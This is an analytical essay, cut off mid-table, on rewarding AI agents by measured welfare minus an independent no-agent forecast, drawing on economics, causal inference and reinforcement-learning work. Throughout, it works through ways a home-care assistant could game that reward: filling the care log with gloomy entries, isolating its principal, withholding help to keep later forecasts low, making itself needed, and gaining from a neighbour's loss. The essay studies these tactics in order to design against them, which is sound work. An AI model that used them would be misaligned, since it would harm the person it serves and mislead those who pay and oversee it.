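# How an AI agent can corrupt the independent forecast its reward is measured against

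## What is a reference forecast, and why pay an AI agent against one?

A reference forecast is a prediction of how well a person would have done without an AI agent's help. Schemes that reward the agent for the difference it makes to that person's life use the forecast as their baseline. Nobody can observe the difference directly, because the person lives through each month only once, with the agent present.

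The person is called the principal: the agent serves the principal, and its reward depends on the principal's welfare. The agent is an AI system that acts on the principal's behalf over weeks or months, for instance by booking appointments, ordering food, answering questions and giving reminders. A second model, the forecaster, is separate from the agent. Its task is to predict the no-agent outcome, meaning the welfare the principal would have had without the agent. That prediction is the reference forecast, and the payment rule subtracts it from what actually happened:

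reward = measured welfare − reference forecast

The credited improvement is the actual outcome minus the forecast. Suppose a home-care assistant looks after one person, whose wellbeing is scored from 0 to 100 each month. This month the score is 62. The forecaster predicted 56 without the assistant, so the assistant gets credit for 6 points. If the score would actually have been 60 without the assistant, the assistant improved it by 2 points but still gets credit for 6. The arithmetic is the same whether the reward is a number that a training algorithm uses to adjust the agent's behaviour or money for the company that runs the agent.

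Interest in rewarding welfare comes from dissatisfaction with the usual training signal, a human rater's preference between two answers. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this signal teaches language models to please people in the next turn of a conversation, even when a less welcome answer would serve them better over months. They want providers to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing, measured by follow-up surveys days or weeks later. Once validated, the surveys would also serve as a training signal. But if someone scores 62 on a follow-up survey, that doesn't show how much the assistant contributed to the score.

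### What the subtraction is for

If an agent has a single principal and cannot influence the forecast, subtracting 56 every month changes the size of the reward but not which action earns the most (the exact condition takes some care to state). The subtraction is still useful because it stops the payer from rewarding good luck and lets the payer compare agents whose principals started from very different positions. It also matters a lot when the agent can choose whom to help.

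*Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) works out that last case for hospitals. When New York published death rates after surgery, hospitals gained by operating on healthier patients, and 2003 research cited in the paper found that severely ill patients fared much worse as a result. In the paper's model, if a regulator rewards a hospital for the average outcome of the patients it treats, the welfare loss compared with the best available treatment policy may be unlimited. The paper proposes estimating how each treated patient would have fared untreated, subtracting that from the actual outcome, and rewarding the hospital for the total over all treated patients. If the estimate is right on average for every type of patient, the hospital earns most by treating exactly the people who benefit, and the loss falls to zero.

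The regulator has to reward the total difference, because if it divides by the number of patients treated, the hospital does best by treating only the type with the largest gain. Wang and colleagues illustrated the three rules with records of 300 horses with colic. They fitted a model of survival with and without surgery and treated its predictions as the truth, counting survival as +1 and death as −1. Rewarding the average outcome yielded a welfare gain of essentially zero per horse, rewarding the average difference yielded 0.008, and rewarding the total difference yielded 0.148, the maximum possible.

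### Simpler references and how they fail

Comparing a person's score with last month's, instead of with a forecast, needs no model, but it gives wrong results even when everyone is honest. A person with a progressive illness may slip from 60 to 55 under excellent care when she would otherwise have dropped to 45, and the comparison counts the assistant's good work as a loss. Someone recovering from an operation will improve anyway, and the assistant gets the credit.

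The comparison also rewards an agent for letting things get worse and then fixing them. Suppose the home-care assistant lets the score fall from 60 in January to 50 in February, then raises it to 62 in March. The March score is 12 points higher than February's, but the person is only 2 points better off than in January. Deducting 10 points for February would remove the advantage, because the monthly changes would then add up to the change over the whole period. The agent gains from this tactic when declines aren't penalized, or when the decline happens before the baseline reading.

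A large public programme now uses a payment rule of this kind. ACCESS is a ten-year payment test, starting July 5, 2026, in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Sutton and Shiff (2025) explain in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* that organisations receive the full amount only when their patients meet measurable health goals. Under *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, issued by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a patient who starts with a systolic blood pressure of 160 counts as a success at 145, a fall of 15. A final reading below 130 also counts, whatever the starting point. CMS reasonably argues that measuring from each patient's own start weakens the incentive to avoid people who are far from the healthy range. But each twelve-month care period needs a valid baseline, and according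 to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, the participating organisations are responsible for collecting it. For depression and anxiety, the measure is a questionnaire that the patient answers, and a first reading from an unusually bad week makes the target easier to reach.

The programme has some checks against exploiting the baseline. Blood pressure readings expire after 15 days, patients may not supply their own, and the annual payment halves in the follow-on period, which makes it less attractive to let a patient relapse and start again. These documents contain no evidence that any participant has exploited the baseline, but the incentive exists and already applies to companies that sell AI care. Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* lists the AI doctor start-up Doctronic among the 150 participants in the first cohort. CMS may also randomly assign a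 small share of applicants to a control group, which would provide direct evidence of what happens without the programme. CMS would use that group to evaluate the programme as a whole, while payments depend on how many patients meet their targets.

Another easy option is to ask the agent what would happen without it. The home-care assistant probably knows more about the person than any outside model does, but it also earns more the lower its answer is. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) studies a milder arrangement, in which an agent scores the harm of each possible action and compares it with the harm of doing nothing. Since doing nothing is always an option, the action the agent takes never looks worse than doing nothing by its own scoring. Lewis-Sandy shows that this does not in general protect the community, because the agent may weigh harms differently from the people who suffer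 them, or may miss harms that arrive late. These problems arise even though the agent cannot profit from the comparison point, since the model treats the harm of doing nothing as independent of the agent's choices. An agent paid for the difference between that harm and the harm of its own action would also have a reason to exaggerate the harm of doing nothing.

### What a separate forecaster adds

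With a separate forecaster, the party that profits from the estimate no longer makes it. The forecaster's builder can train it on people who never had an assistant, so that it learns how scores change with age, illness, season and recovery. Comparing scores with its forecasts can then reward an assistant for slowing a decline, but not for a recovery that would have happened anyway. The forecaster's operator doesn't gain from a low forecast, at least if the contract keeps the forecasting business separate from the assistant business.

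Keeping the forecast separate from the agent does not make it accurate. Wang and colleagues also tested their rule on data from 7,264 patients in a stroke trial, again using fitted outcomes in place of the true ones. A payer who knew everything the hospital knew could obtain a gain of 0.025 per patient on the study's outcome scale. When the payer's estimate of the untreated outcome left out individual characteristics, the rule produced a loss of 0.049, and adding age and sex to the estimate increased the loss to 0.064. The hospital in the model had not influenced the estimate, but it knew more than the payer and could select patients who would do better than the estimate implied. An AI agent that works alongside its principal will usually know more than the forecaster too.

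No published proposal or deployed system appears to combine an AI agent, a measure of one person's welfare, and a separate model's forecast of what that welfare would be without the agent. The closest formal work is by Wang and colleagues, who study hospitals rather than AI systems. Anderson and colleagues suggest models that predict a conversation's outcome from part of it, but those predictions assume the assistant is present. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* proposes paying suppliers, including AI assistant companies, according to the benefit that an independent assessor finds, on the grounds that suppliers currently control how their own success is measured. Its planned 200-person pilot concerns people's social lives, and its payment formula does not include a computed forecast.

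The closest working arrangement pays companies for saving money. In Medicare's WISeR model, private technology companies use AI to judge requests for certain services in six states, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that they can receive a share of the savings on the services they turn down. Medicare cannot observe a payment it never made, so CMS calculates the "averted spending" and adjusts the companies' share for accuracy and timeliness. According to the National Law Review, the calculation multiplies the number of unpaid requests by the average of past payments in the region. The companies are therefore paid against a reference figure for something that did not happen, but an average bill is far easier to estimate than what one person's wellbeing would have been if her life had gone differently.

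### The assumption underneath

The scheme depends on an assumption that is easiest to see in a formal definition of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what a person got with what she would have got if the agent had taken some default action. Write *a* for the agent's action, *ā* for the default, *x* for the context (for example a patient's medical history), *y* for the outcome and *U* for the person's utility, a number for how well off she is. With *Y\** as the outcome that would have followed from the default, the harm is

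harm = expected value of max{0, U(ā, x, Y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

given everything that actually happened. Benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. If the default is "no agent", that difference is what the payment rule tries to estimate. (Whether "no agent" means that the assistant never arrived or that it is absent this month turns out to matter.)

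The identity also shows that the credited improvement can miss harm to individuals, however good the forecast is. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients and two treatments that each leave 80% alive. Both treatments earn the same credited improvement. One never makes anyone worse off, but the other kills some patients who would have recovered without it, 10% of all those treated.

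The formula uses the same value of the context, *x*, on both sides. Richens and colleagues can do this because they define the context as whatever the action does not cause, and count anything it can influence as an outcome. They also focus on single actions, where the two are easy to separate. A payer who runs a forecaster month after month can't assume that the agent hasn't affected the context. On the assistant's first day, everything in the file predates it. By the sixth month, the care log, the pharmacy record and the person's own account of her health all reflect the assistant's work. A forecaster that takes them as background treats effects of the agent as facts about the world without it.

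That assumption fails when the reference forecast depends in any way on what the agent does, which is called contamination. Suppose the assistant fills the care log with gloomy entries and the forecast drops from 56 to 50. The credited improvement doubles from 6 to 12, although the person's life hasn't changed. A cautious writing style would have the same effect even if the assistant didn't intend it, and so would a training process that happened to reinforce whichever style preceded higher rewards.

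The assistant can influence the forecast through the records it keeps, such as logs and appointment histories. If the forecaster runs on a language model, the assistant's messages and summaries may also sway it. The principal, who talks to the assistant every day, may start to describe her condition in its terms when the forecaster's operator asks about it. The assistant also changes her surroundings, including the habits of relatives and neighbours whose scores the forecaster may use for comparison. Even without tampering, an assistant and a forecaster with similar training may misjudge the same situations in the same direction.

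Whether an agent can corrupt a forecast depends largely on when the forecaster's inputs are fixed. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward is written inside an envelope. The agent cannot influence the contents if the envelope was sealed an hour ago, but if the contents will only be added an hour from now, it can write them itself. Similarly, an agent cannot change inputs that were fixed before it acted, but it may be able to influence those that are fixed later.

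| Term | Meaning | In the home-care example |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen input | Information fixed before the agent began to act | A hospital letter from the month before the assistant arrived |
| Live input | Information recorded after the agent began to act | Last week's entry in the care log |
| Action-independence | The expected reference forecast is the same whatever the agent does | The forecast averages 56 whether the assistant works hard, idles or writes gloomy notes |
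| Input provenance | A record of where each input came from, when it was made and who could have altered it | "Care log, June 3, entry by the assistant, no later edits" |
| Spillover | An effect of the agent on people or quantities that serve as comparisons | A neighbour in the comparison group starts sharing the meals the assistant orders |
| Error correlation | The degree to which two models err on the same cases in the same direction | Agent and forecaster both underrate how well widowed people cope alone |

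## When does subtracting a forecast leave the agent's incentives intact?

Subtracting a reference forecast leaves the agent's incentives intact if nothing the agent does can change the forecast on average. The proof takes a few lines. Write W(a) for the principal's expected welfare when the agent takes action *a*, and F(a) for the expected forecast when it takes that action. The expected reward is W(a) − F(a), so the reward for action a₁ exceeds the reward for action a₂ by

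[W(a₁) − W(a₂)] − [F(a₁) − F(a₂)]

The first bracket is the difference in the principal's welfare. The second is zero if the forecast is action-independent, because F(a) is then the same for every action. The difference in reward then equals the difference in welfare, so the agent ranks its actions by the principal's welfare. If the home-care assistant can bring this month's score to 62 by arranging visits or to 59 by sending reminders, its reward is 3 points higher for arranging visits, whether the forecast is 40, 56 or 80.

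An action-independent forecast can still vary with the season or at random, since the agent controls neither. It can even use information that arrives after the agent has acted, provided the action had no effect on that information. The proof covers only averages, so a risk-averse agent might still favour actions that make its reward steadier.

Some dependence of the forecast on the agent's action is harmless. If the forecast rose by half a point for every point of welfare, the differences in reward between actions would halve, but the actions would rank the same. But if a₁ leads to a forecast *d* points lower than a₂ does, the agent gets more reward from a₁ even if a₁ is worse for the principal by less than *d*. A payer who doesn't know in advance how every action affects welfare can't rule out such a pair, so only action-independence guarantees that the agent's incentives stay intact.

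### The same condition in other fields

Researchers who train teams of AI agents met this condition when they tried to work out how much each member contributes to a shared result. One solution is a difference reward, which pays an agent the team's result minus the result the team would have had if that agent had taken some default action. For this to work, each agent's own reward must rank its actions as the team's reward does, a property called factoredness. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, define it for teams whose members act in a fixed order. Let R be the team's reward, U the reward paid to one agent, and a₁ and a₂ any two actions open to that agent. U is factored if, whatever fixed actions the teammates take,

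sign[U(a₁) − U(a₂)] = sign[R(a₁) − R(a₂)]

They prove, using the cancellation above, that U = R − b is factored for any baseline *b* that depends only on what teammates did before the agent's turn. Those earlier moves are the same whether the agent takes a₁ or a₂, so *b* is the same too. U(a₁) − U(a₂) therefore equals R(a₁) − R(a₂), and the two differences have the same sign.

The proof doesn't require *b* to be a good estimate of anything. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* similarly reports that a reward replacing the agent's own move with a fixed stand-in is factored no matter which stand-in the designer picks.

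However, the definition holds the teammates' actions fixed, so a baseline computed from what teammates did *after* the agent's turn would pass the test, even though in practice later teammates react to the agent. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid this problem by including only earlier moves in the baseline. A forecaster that reads a visiting nurse's notes has the same problem, because the nurse writes about a household that the assistant has already changed.

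The condition also appears inside the algorithms that train many AI systems. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, and they usually subtract a baseline first to make the updates less noisy. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) includes a one-line proof that this is safe. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, b(s) for the baseline, and ∇ for the rate of change as training adjusts the agent. The baseline's contribution to the average update in that situation is

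Σ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ln π(a|s) = b(s) ∇Σ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

where the sum runs over all actions, whose probabilities always add up to 1. If the baseline depends on the action, it can't move outside the sum, and the contribution may not vanish. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against thinking of a baseline as a penalty or an extra reward, since an action-independent one changes only the noise. A contaminated forecast, by contrast, does act as an extra reward, and the agent can earn it without helping anyone.

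*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states that, for language models, the baseline may be random and may depend on the prompt, but given the prompt it must be independent of the model's output. One popular method samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts from each answer's score the average score of the others. Another subtracts the average of the whole group, including the answer itself. This baseline depends on the answer, but the only effect is to shrink every result by the same proportion. With ten answers, each result is nine-tenths of what the first method gives, so the answers keep the same ranking.

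*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that closely resembles the payment scheme. One language model, the Thinker, writes reasoning, and a second, the Solver, reads it and answers a mathematics problem. The Thinker's reward starts from the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged if the solo score doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. They ensure this by giving the Solver only the original problem when measuring its solo score.

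In the main comparison, with four base models, this reward raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a reward shared equally by both roles. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. The method works because the Solver can attempt the same problem with and without help, whereas a principal can't repeat the same month to make that comparison.

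Economists reached the condition much earlier, while studying how to get honest information from people with their own interests. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considers a company whose divisional managers can gain by misinforming head office. He proposes paying each manager his own division's profit, plus the profit head office expects from the other divisions, minus a constant. Each manager then does best by maximising the company's total profit. Groves describes the constant as a fixed charge, like the price of a franchise. Its size does not affect the managers' incentives.

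Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, studies the version for public decisions, where the subtracted term may depend on other people's reports but not on the recipient's own. He also proves the converse, that if people's possible preferences vary smoothly from one to another, every payment scheme that always makes honest reporting the best choice has this form. When only a few separate preferences are possible, other schemes can work too. The theorem concerns reports rather than forecasts, but it fits the argument about a₁ and a₂, because in both settings a payer can allow some dependence only by knowing a lot about which cases can arise.

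### Inaccurate forecasts and contaminated ones

A forecast can be badly wrong without distorting the agent's choices. Suppose the principal would score 60 without the assistant and the forecaster always predicts 50. An assistant that brings the score to 62 gets credit for 12 points instead of 2, and one that brings it to 65 gets credit for 15 instead of 5. The better work earns 3 points more whether the forecast is 50 or 60. However, the payer pays for 10 extra points every month, and the error may determine whether the assistant's company takes the job. If the forecast were 10 points too high, the company would lose 8 points for raising the score from 60 to 62 and would probably turn the contract down.

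Forecast errors affect the agent's behaviour if they differ between people and the agent can choose whom to serve. That choice changes the forecast, as it did for the hospitals in Wang and colleagues' model. Once the agent has chosen whom to serve, an error that doesn't respond to its behaviour doesn't affect what it prefers to do.

Conversely, a forecast can pass an accuracy test and still be contaminated. For example, a forecaster might predict 4 points too high when the care log is cheerful and 4 points too low when it is gloomy. Its average error would be zero on a test set with equal numbers of both, but an assistant that switched from cheerful entries to gloomy ones would still gain 8 points a month. To find contamination, a tester would have to vary the agent's behaviour, hold everything else about the principal constant, and see whether the forecast changes.

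### What contamination costs

How much the principal loses depends on how effective the agent is at moving the forecast. Suppose the assistant has one unit of effort to divide each month. It spends a share *x* on helping, which raises welfare by 10√x points, and the rest on depressing the forecast, which lowers it by 5√(1 − x) points. The square roots mean that each activity yields less and less as the assistant does more of it. If the forecast would otherwise have been right, the assistant's pay is

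10√x + 5√(1 − x)

This is largest when a little more effort would add the same amount in either use, so 5/√x = 2.5/√(1 − x), which gives x = 0.8.

| Share of effort spent on helping | Real gain in welfare | Fall in the forecast | Credited improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The principal loses 1.1 points of help while the credited improvement rises by 1.2. Someone who looked only at the credited figure would conclude that the assistant had improved.

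The loss shrinks quickly when the forecast is hard to move. If the assistant could lower it by at most 1 point instead of 5, it would devote about 1% of its effort to doing so, and the principal would lose only 0.05 points. If it could lower the forecast by up to 10 points, it would devote half its effort to that, and the real gain would fall to 7.1. These figures depend on the square roots, which make the first small effort at lowering the forecast very rewarding. If helping and lowering the forecast had constant returns of 10 and 5 respectively, the assistant would put all its effort into helping.

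In this example the principal is still better off with the assistant than without it, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose she would score 60 this month, the forecast is also 60, and the assistant talks her out of her weekly visits to her sister. Her score falls by 3, to 57. The missing visits in her calendar look like a sign of decline, so the forecaster lowers its prediction by 8, to 52. The assistant earns the difference, 5 points, even though it made her life worse. Harming her raises the assistant's reward whenever the forecast falls by more than her score does.

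With the signs of the same numbers reversed, the scheme can discourage good work. If the assistant persuades her to join a walking group, her score may rise by 3, but the forecaster may read this as a sign of robust health and raise its prediction by 8. The assistant would then lose 5 points, so it has no reason to suggest the group, even though nobody has deceived anyone and every record is true.

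### When this month's help raises next month's forecast

So far, an "action" has meant everything the agent does while the forecast is in use. A payer who keeps an assistant for years will want fresh forecasts, perhaps on the first of each month. Nothing the assistant does in March can change a forecast issued on March 1, so action-independence holds within the month. But the April forecast will take the March score into account, so an assistant that looks ahead has a reason to keep that score low.

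This is the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance in setting future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". An enterprise that does well this year earns more now but faces a harder target next year. Suppose the assistant's help would raise the January score by 1 point but also raise the forecast by 0.2 points in each of the next six months. Helping would add 1 point to its reward in January and subtract 1.2 points by July, so the assistant does better by withholding help. If the forecast rose by only 0.1 points a month, helping would still increase its total reward, but only by 0.4 points. Electricity customers who are paid to cut their use below a recent average have a similar reason to use more on the days that set the average.

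More accurate monthly forecasts don't necessarily help, because the result depends on whether "no agent" means the assistant never came or is absent this month. Suppose an assistant can help someone take her medicines correctly over six months in two ways. It can sort her pills every month, which adds 3 points a month for as long as it continues. Or it can teach her a routine in the first month, which adds 4 points every month whether or not the assistant is still there.

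| Kind of help | Total gain over six months | Credit if "no agent" means it never came | Credit if "no agent" means absent this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the pills | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Teaching the routine | 24 | 24 | 4 |

The last column assumes perfect forecasts. From the second month on, the forecaster correctly predicts that the principal would manage her medicines even if the assistant disappeared, so teaching earns nothing more, and the assistant earns most by making itself needed. An agent's incentives stay intact over the whole period only if the reference is what would have happened had the agent never arrived, and if nothing the agent does changes the estimate of that outcome.

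The same problem affects a proof in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* by Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020). At each step, their method subtracts the average reward that the agent's own policy would have earned in the current situation. They argue that the sum of these subtractions is an unbiased baseline. But the sum includes later situations, and their proof takes it outside the average over current actions. That step is valid only if the current action does not affect which situations arise later. When it does, the agent gets no credit for reaching a situation in which every available action earns a high reward, just as the assistant gets none for the later months of a routine it taught.

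An earlier work, *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, shows how to avoid this. A comparison is factored if it replaces the agent's own move and everything else the agent can affect, including later events.

The ratchet effect also makes performance less informative. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies an agent who knows its own ability better than the principal does, over two periods with a new contract in each. In the first period, agents of different ability often choose the same performance, so the principal learns little about which of them could do more. Promising never to revise the target would avoid the ratchet effect, but it is wasteful when neither side knows at the start what a reasonable target is. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* gives the example of a firm that installs new machinery. Adjusting the work standard as the firm learns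 is efficient, but it weakens the workers' incentives today. A payer faces the same choice between a fixed forecast that grows out of date and an updated one that the assistant can influence.

Evidence on whether people hold back in practice is mixed. In an experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), workers restricted their output substantially when there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated the effect, whether it favoured firms or workers. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, finds that targets rise after good performance. But managers who had done well tended to see their next target as easier, which counts against a ratchet effect.

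A forecast that rises after a good month therefore doesn't prove there is a problem. If the principal's score rose because she recovered from an illness, a higher forecast takes away no credit that the assistant deserved. The experiment is less reassuring, because a model in training can't switch to another employer. Competition between assistant companies might discipline the companies, but it wouldn't change the reward that a training algorithm gives the model.

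### Tracing the incentive through a diagram

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams to find where an agent might gain by interfering with its own reward. These diagrams show the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. Arrows into circles and diamonds show what can affect what. An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. Such a path makes an incentive possible but not certain, since an arrow shows only that one thing *may* depend on another.

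For the home-care assistant, the main paths are these:

- assistant's action → principal's welfare → measured score → reward
- assistant's action → care log → reference forecast → reward
- assistant's action → principal's welfare → pharmacy and activity records → reference forecast → reward

The payer wants the assistant to work through the first path. Gloomy entries reach the forecaster through the second. Real changes in the principal's life reach it through the third, by way of honest records, as with the weekly visits and the walking group. The assistant can't affect frozen inputs, so if the forecaster reads only those and doesn't change in response to the assistant's work, there is no path from the action to the forecast.

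The second path matches what Everitt and colleagues call tampering with a reward function's inputs. They illustrate it with a simulated agent that earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. The agent can carry diamonds there, but it can also stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and it earns most by filling its view with pictures and then walking to the goal. They define tampering as changing the relationship between the facts and the observation beyond its intended range. Contamination is broader, because it includes true pharmacy records as well as misleading care logs, and only the misleading logs count as tampering. A payer who verified every entry in the records would therefore close the second path but leave the third open.

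Their analysis also suggests a drawback to keeping the forecaster's information separate from the agent's. An agent that chooses its actions using the same observations its reward function uses has some reason to keep them accurate. When the two use different observations, the agent loses that reason and its incentive to tamper grows. An assistant that plans its work from the care log would plan worse if it made false entries, but if it writes a separate monthly summary for the forecaster, it can distort the summary without harming its own planning.

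Everitt and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. This is action-independence applied to learning a reward function. One way to achieve it is to use the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Here, that would mean giving the forecaster the records that would have existed if the assistant had never been introduced. This removes the assistant's influence in principle, but nobody has those records, so someone has to estimate them. The estimate can be sound only if the processes that produce the records can be learned and work the same way with or without the assistant.

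## How does an agent's work enter a forecast that never looks at the agent?

Suppose the forecaster's operator excludes everything the assistant writes from the forecaster's inputs, leaving only a sleep tracker, bank statements and a clinic's appointment register, none of which the assistant can edit. If the assistant does its job, it changes how the principal sleeps, what she buys and how often she sees a doctor, so its work still affects the forecast through those records, as in the walking-group example.

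Statisticians call such quantities post-treatment variables, because the treatment (here, the assistant's help) may already have affected them by the time anyone records them. Take a forecaster with one live input, *x*, the number of hours a week that the principal spends out of the house. From people who never had an assistant, it has learned the rule

forecast = α + βx

with α = 51 and β = 0.5, so each extra hour goes with half a point more wellbeing. Without the assistant the principal would spend 10 hours out and score 56, which is exactly what the rule predicts. With the assistant she scores 62, a true effect of 6.

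| Effect of the assistant on her hours out | x | Forecast | Credited improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 56 | 6 |
| Raises them by 4 | 14 | 58 | 4 |
| Keeps them down by 4 | 6 | 54 | 8 |

The assistant is credited with the true effect minus β times the change in *x*. An honest assistant that gets the principal out of the house therefore loses a third of its credit. If the outings produced the whole benefit, at half a point an hour, the forecast would rise as much as her score and the assistant would get no credit.

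This gives the assistant an incentive to choose help that doesn't change the forecaster's inputs. Suppose it can take her on walks, which raise her score by 6 and her hours by 4, or get her heating repaired, which raises her score by 5 and doesn't change her hours. Its reward is 4 for the walks and 5 for the heating. Grocery deliveries that raise her score by only 3 but save her 6 hours of errands bring a reward of 6, so the assistant gets the largest reward for the option that helps her least.

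A better forecaster can make this worse. The coefficient β is large when *x* predicts wellbeing well, so the live inputs that most improve accuracy for people without assistants are often the ones through which an assistant changes the forecast most.

### Leaving the variable out

The obvious response is to delete the variable, and *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (Caetano, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens then. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group's outcome with the change in an untreated group's outcome over the same period. It assumes that the two outcomes would have changed equally without the treatment, at least among people who are alike in certain respects. A bad control helps predict how the outcome would have changed without the treatment, but the treatment also affects it. In studies of job loss, occupation can be a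 bad control because earnings grow at different rates in different occupations, and losing a job can push someone into another occupation.

Including occupation as a control biases the estimate, because the analyst uses the occupation people ended up in instead of the one they would otherwise have had. Dropping it amounts to assuming that earnings growth never depended on occupation. Caetano and colleagues derive both biases and conclude that dropping a bad control only changes the form of the bias.

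For someone who rewards an agent, however, the two biases affect incentives differently. If all the remaining inputs are frozen, leaving out her hours makes the forecast less accurate, but the assistant's actions can't affect it. The assistant's incentives towards the principal therefore stay intact, whereas including her hours would distort them. Caetano and colleagues want an accurate estimate of an average effect, so they have no such reason to prefer one bias to the other.

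A better option they offer is to use the variable's value from before the treatment. This is enough if untreated people with the same starting value and the same other characteristics show how the variable would have developed in the treated group, or if later values add nothing to the prediction once the analyst knows the starting value. If neither is true, the analyst may still be able to estimate the value the variable would have had without the treatment, and use that. For the principal, this would mean finding people without assistants who also started at 10 hours and resemble her in age, health and whatever else affects how much people go out. If they still average 10 hours, the operator enters 10 in the rule instead of 14, and the forecast is 56 again.

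These results concern averages over groups, but a payer needs a figure for one person. If the principal would have broken her hip in the fourth month with or without the assistant, a forecast from her starting values doesn't account for the fracture and is far too high from then on.

Caetano and colleagues applied their methods to 3,231 Americans, 748 of whom lost a job through a layoff or closure between 1994 and 2002. They estimated that job loss moved people into occupations with wages 2.6% lower and reduced their earnings by about 7%. Standard regressions put the earnings loss at almost 10%, whether or not they included occupation. Much of the gap between the two estimates seems to come from the regressions, because a more modern method gave effects within 3–4% of the size of the main estimate, whether it included or dropped occupation. A machine-learning estimator that used only the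 occupation before the job loss gave an effect 9% larger than the main estimate.

The bias was modest in this case, but the estimates with and without occupation were closer to each other than to the main estimate. A payer who used the common check of running a forecaster with and without a variable, such as the principal's hours out, therefore couldn't conclude from similar answers that the variable was harmless. A more useful test is to run the forecaster for some months before the assistant starts, when the credited improvement should average zero. Passing this test supports the assumptions about what would happen without an assistant, but it can't prove that they still hold later.

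### When the comparison people change too

A forecaster can also look at other people instead of the principal's live records. Economists do this with the synthetic control method, which builds a stand-in for one case from a weighted mix of others. The analyst chooses the weights so that the mix resembles the case before the intervention, then keeps them fixed and uses the mix's later outcome as the forecast. The method assumes that the intervention affects none of the cases in the mix.

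Suppose the principal's mix gives a weight of 0.5 to her neighbour and 0.5 to a group of people in another town. Without the assistant, the neighbour would score 54 and the group would average 58, so the mix would correctly give 56. But the neighbour now shares the meals the assistant orders, which raises her score by 4 to 58. The mix then gives 58, so the assistant gets credit for 4 points instead of 6.

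The assistant loses half a point for each point the neighbour gains and earns half a point for each point she loses. If it books the last free physiotherapy appointments for the principal and the neighbour's score falls by 4 as a result, the credited improvement is 8. The assistant has only looked after its principal, but the scoring rule rewards it for the neighbour's loss.

Di Stefano and Mellace (2026), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, show how to keep an affected case in the mix and remove its influence afterwards. The analyst builds a second mix, for the neighbour, in which the principal may also appear. Suppose her weight there is 0.4. The assistant has raised the principal's score by 6, so the neighbour's mix is 2.4 points too high, and her apparent gain is 1.6 instead of 4. Write θ for the true effect on the principal and γ for the true effect on the neighbour. The two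 raw gaps between actual scores and mixes are then

4 = θ − 0.5γ

1.6 = γ − 0.4θ

The payer knows the gaps and the weights, so only θ and γ are unknown. Solving the equations gives

θ = (4 + 0.5 × 1.6) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 4.8 / 0.8 = 6

γ = (1.6 + 0.4 × 4) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 3.2 / 0.8 = 4

The correction also works for harmful spillovers. In the physiotherapy case, the same formulas correct the raw gaps of 8 and −6.4 to 6 and −4, so the assistant no longer profits from the neighbour's loss. Di Stefano and Mellace prove that the corrected figure for the principal equals her actual score minus a weighted combination of unaffected cases, because the neighbour's score cancels out. If those cases are in fact unaffected, the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

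To use the correction, the payer must know in advance everyone the assistant might affect, and the assistant must not affect anyone else in the mixes. The weights must come from data recorded before the assistant arrived. Each mix, including the neighbour's, must also accurately predict what its case would have scored without the assistant, because the correction amplifies errors of fit. The factor here is 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.25. Di Stefano and Mellace suggest that the full correction is safe when the factor is below about 1.25, so this example is at the limit. If both mixes were 1 point too high, the corrected credit would be about 1.9 points too low.

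An incomplete list of affected people also causes errors. Suppose the assistant raises a third person's score by 4, but the payer has listed her as unaffected. If she has a weight of 0.2 in the principal's mix and none in the neighbour's, the first raw gap shrinks from 4 to 3.2, and the correction gives 5 instead of 6. In a village or a care home, it may be hard to identify people the assistant can't affect.

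Di Stefano and Mellace tested the method on German reunification in 1990. Austria has a weight of 0.42 in the mix of countries that stands in for West Germany, and reunification may have affected Austria too. Their estimates of the average effect on West German income per head, in dollars a year from 1990 to 2003, depend heavily on how the analyst handles Austria.

| Treatment of Austria | Estimated effect on West Germany |
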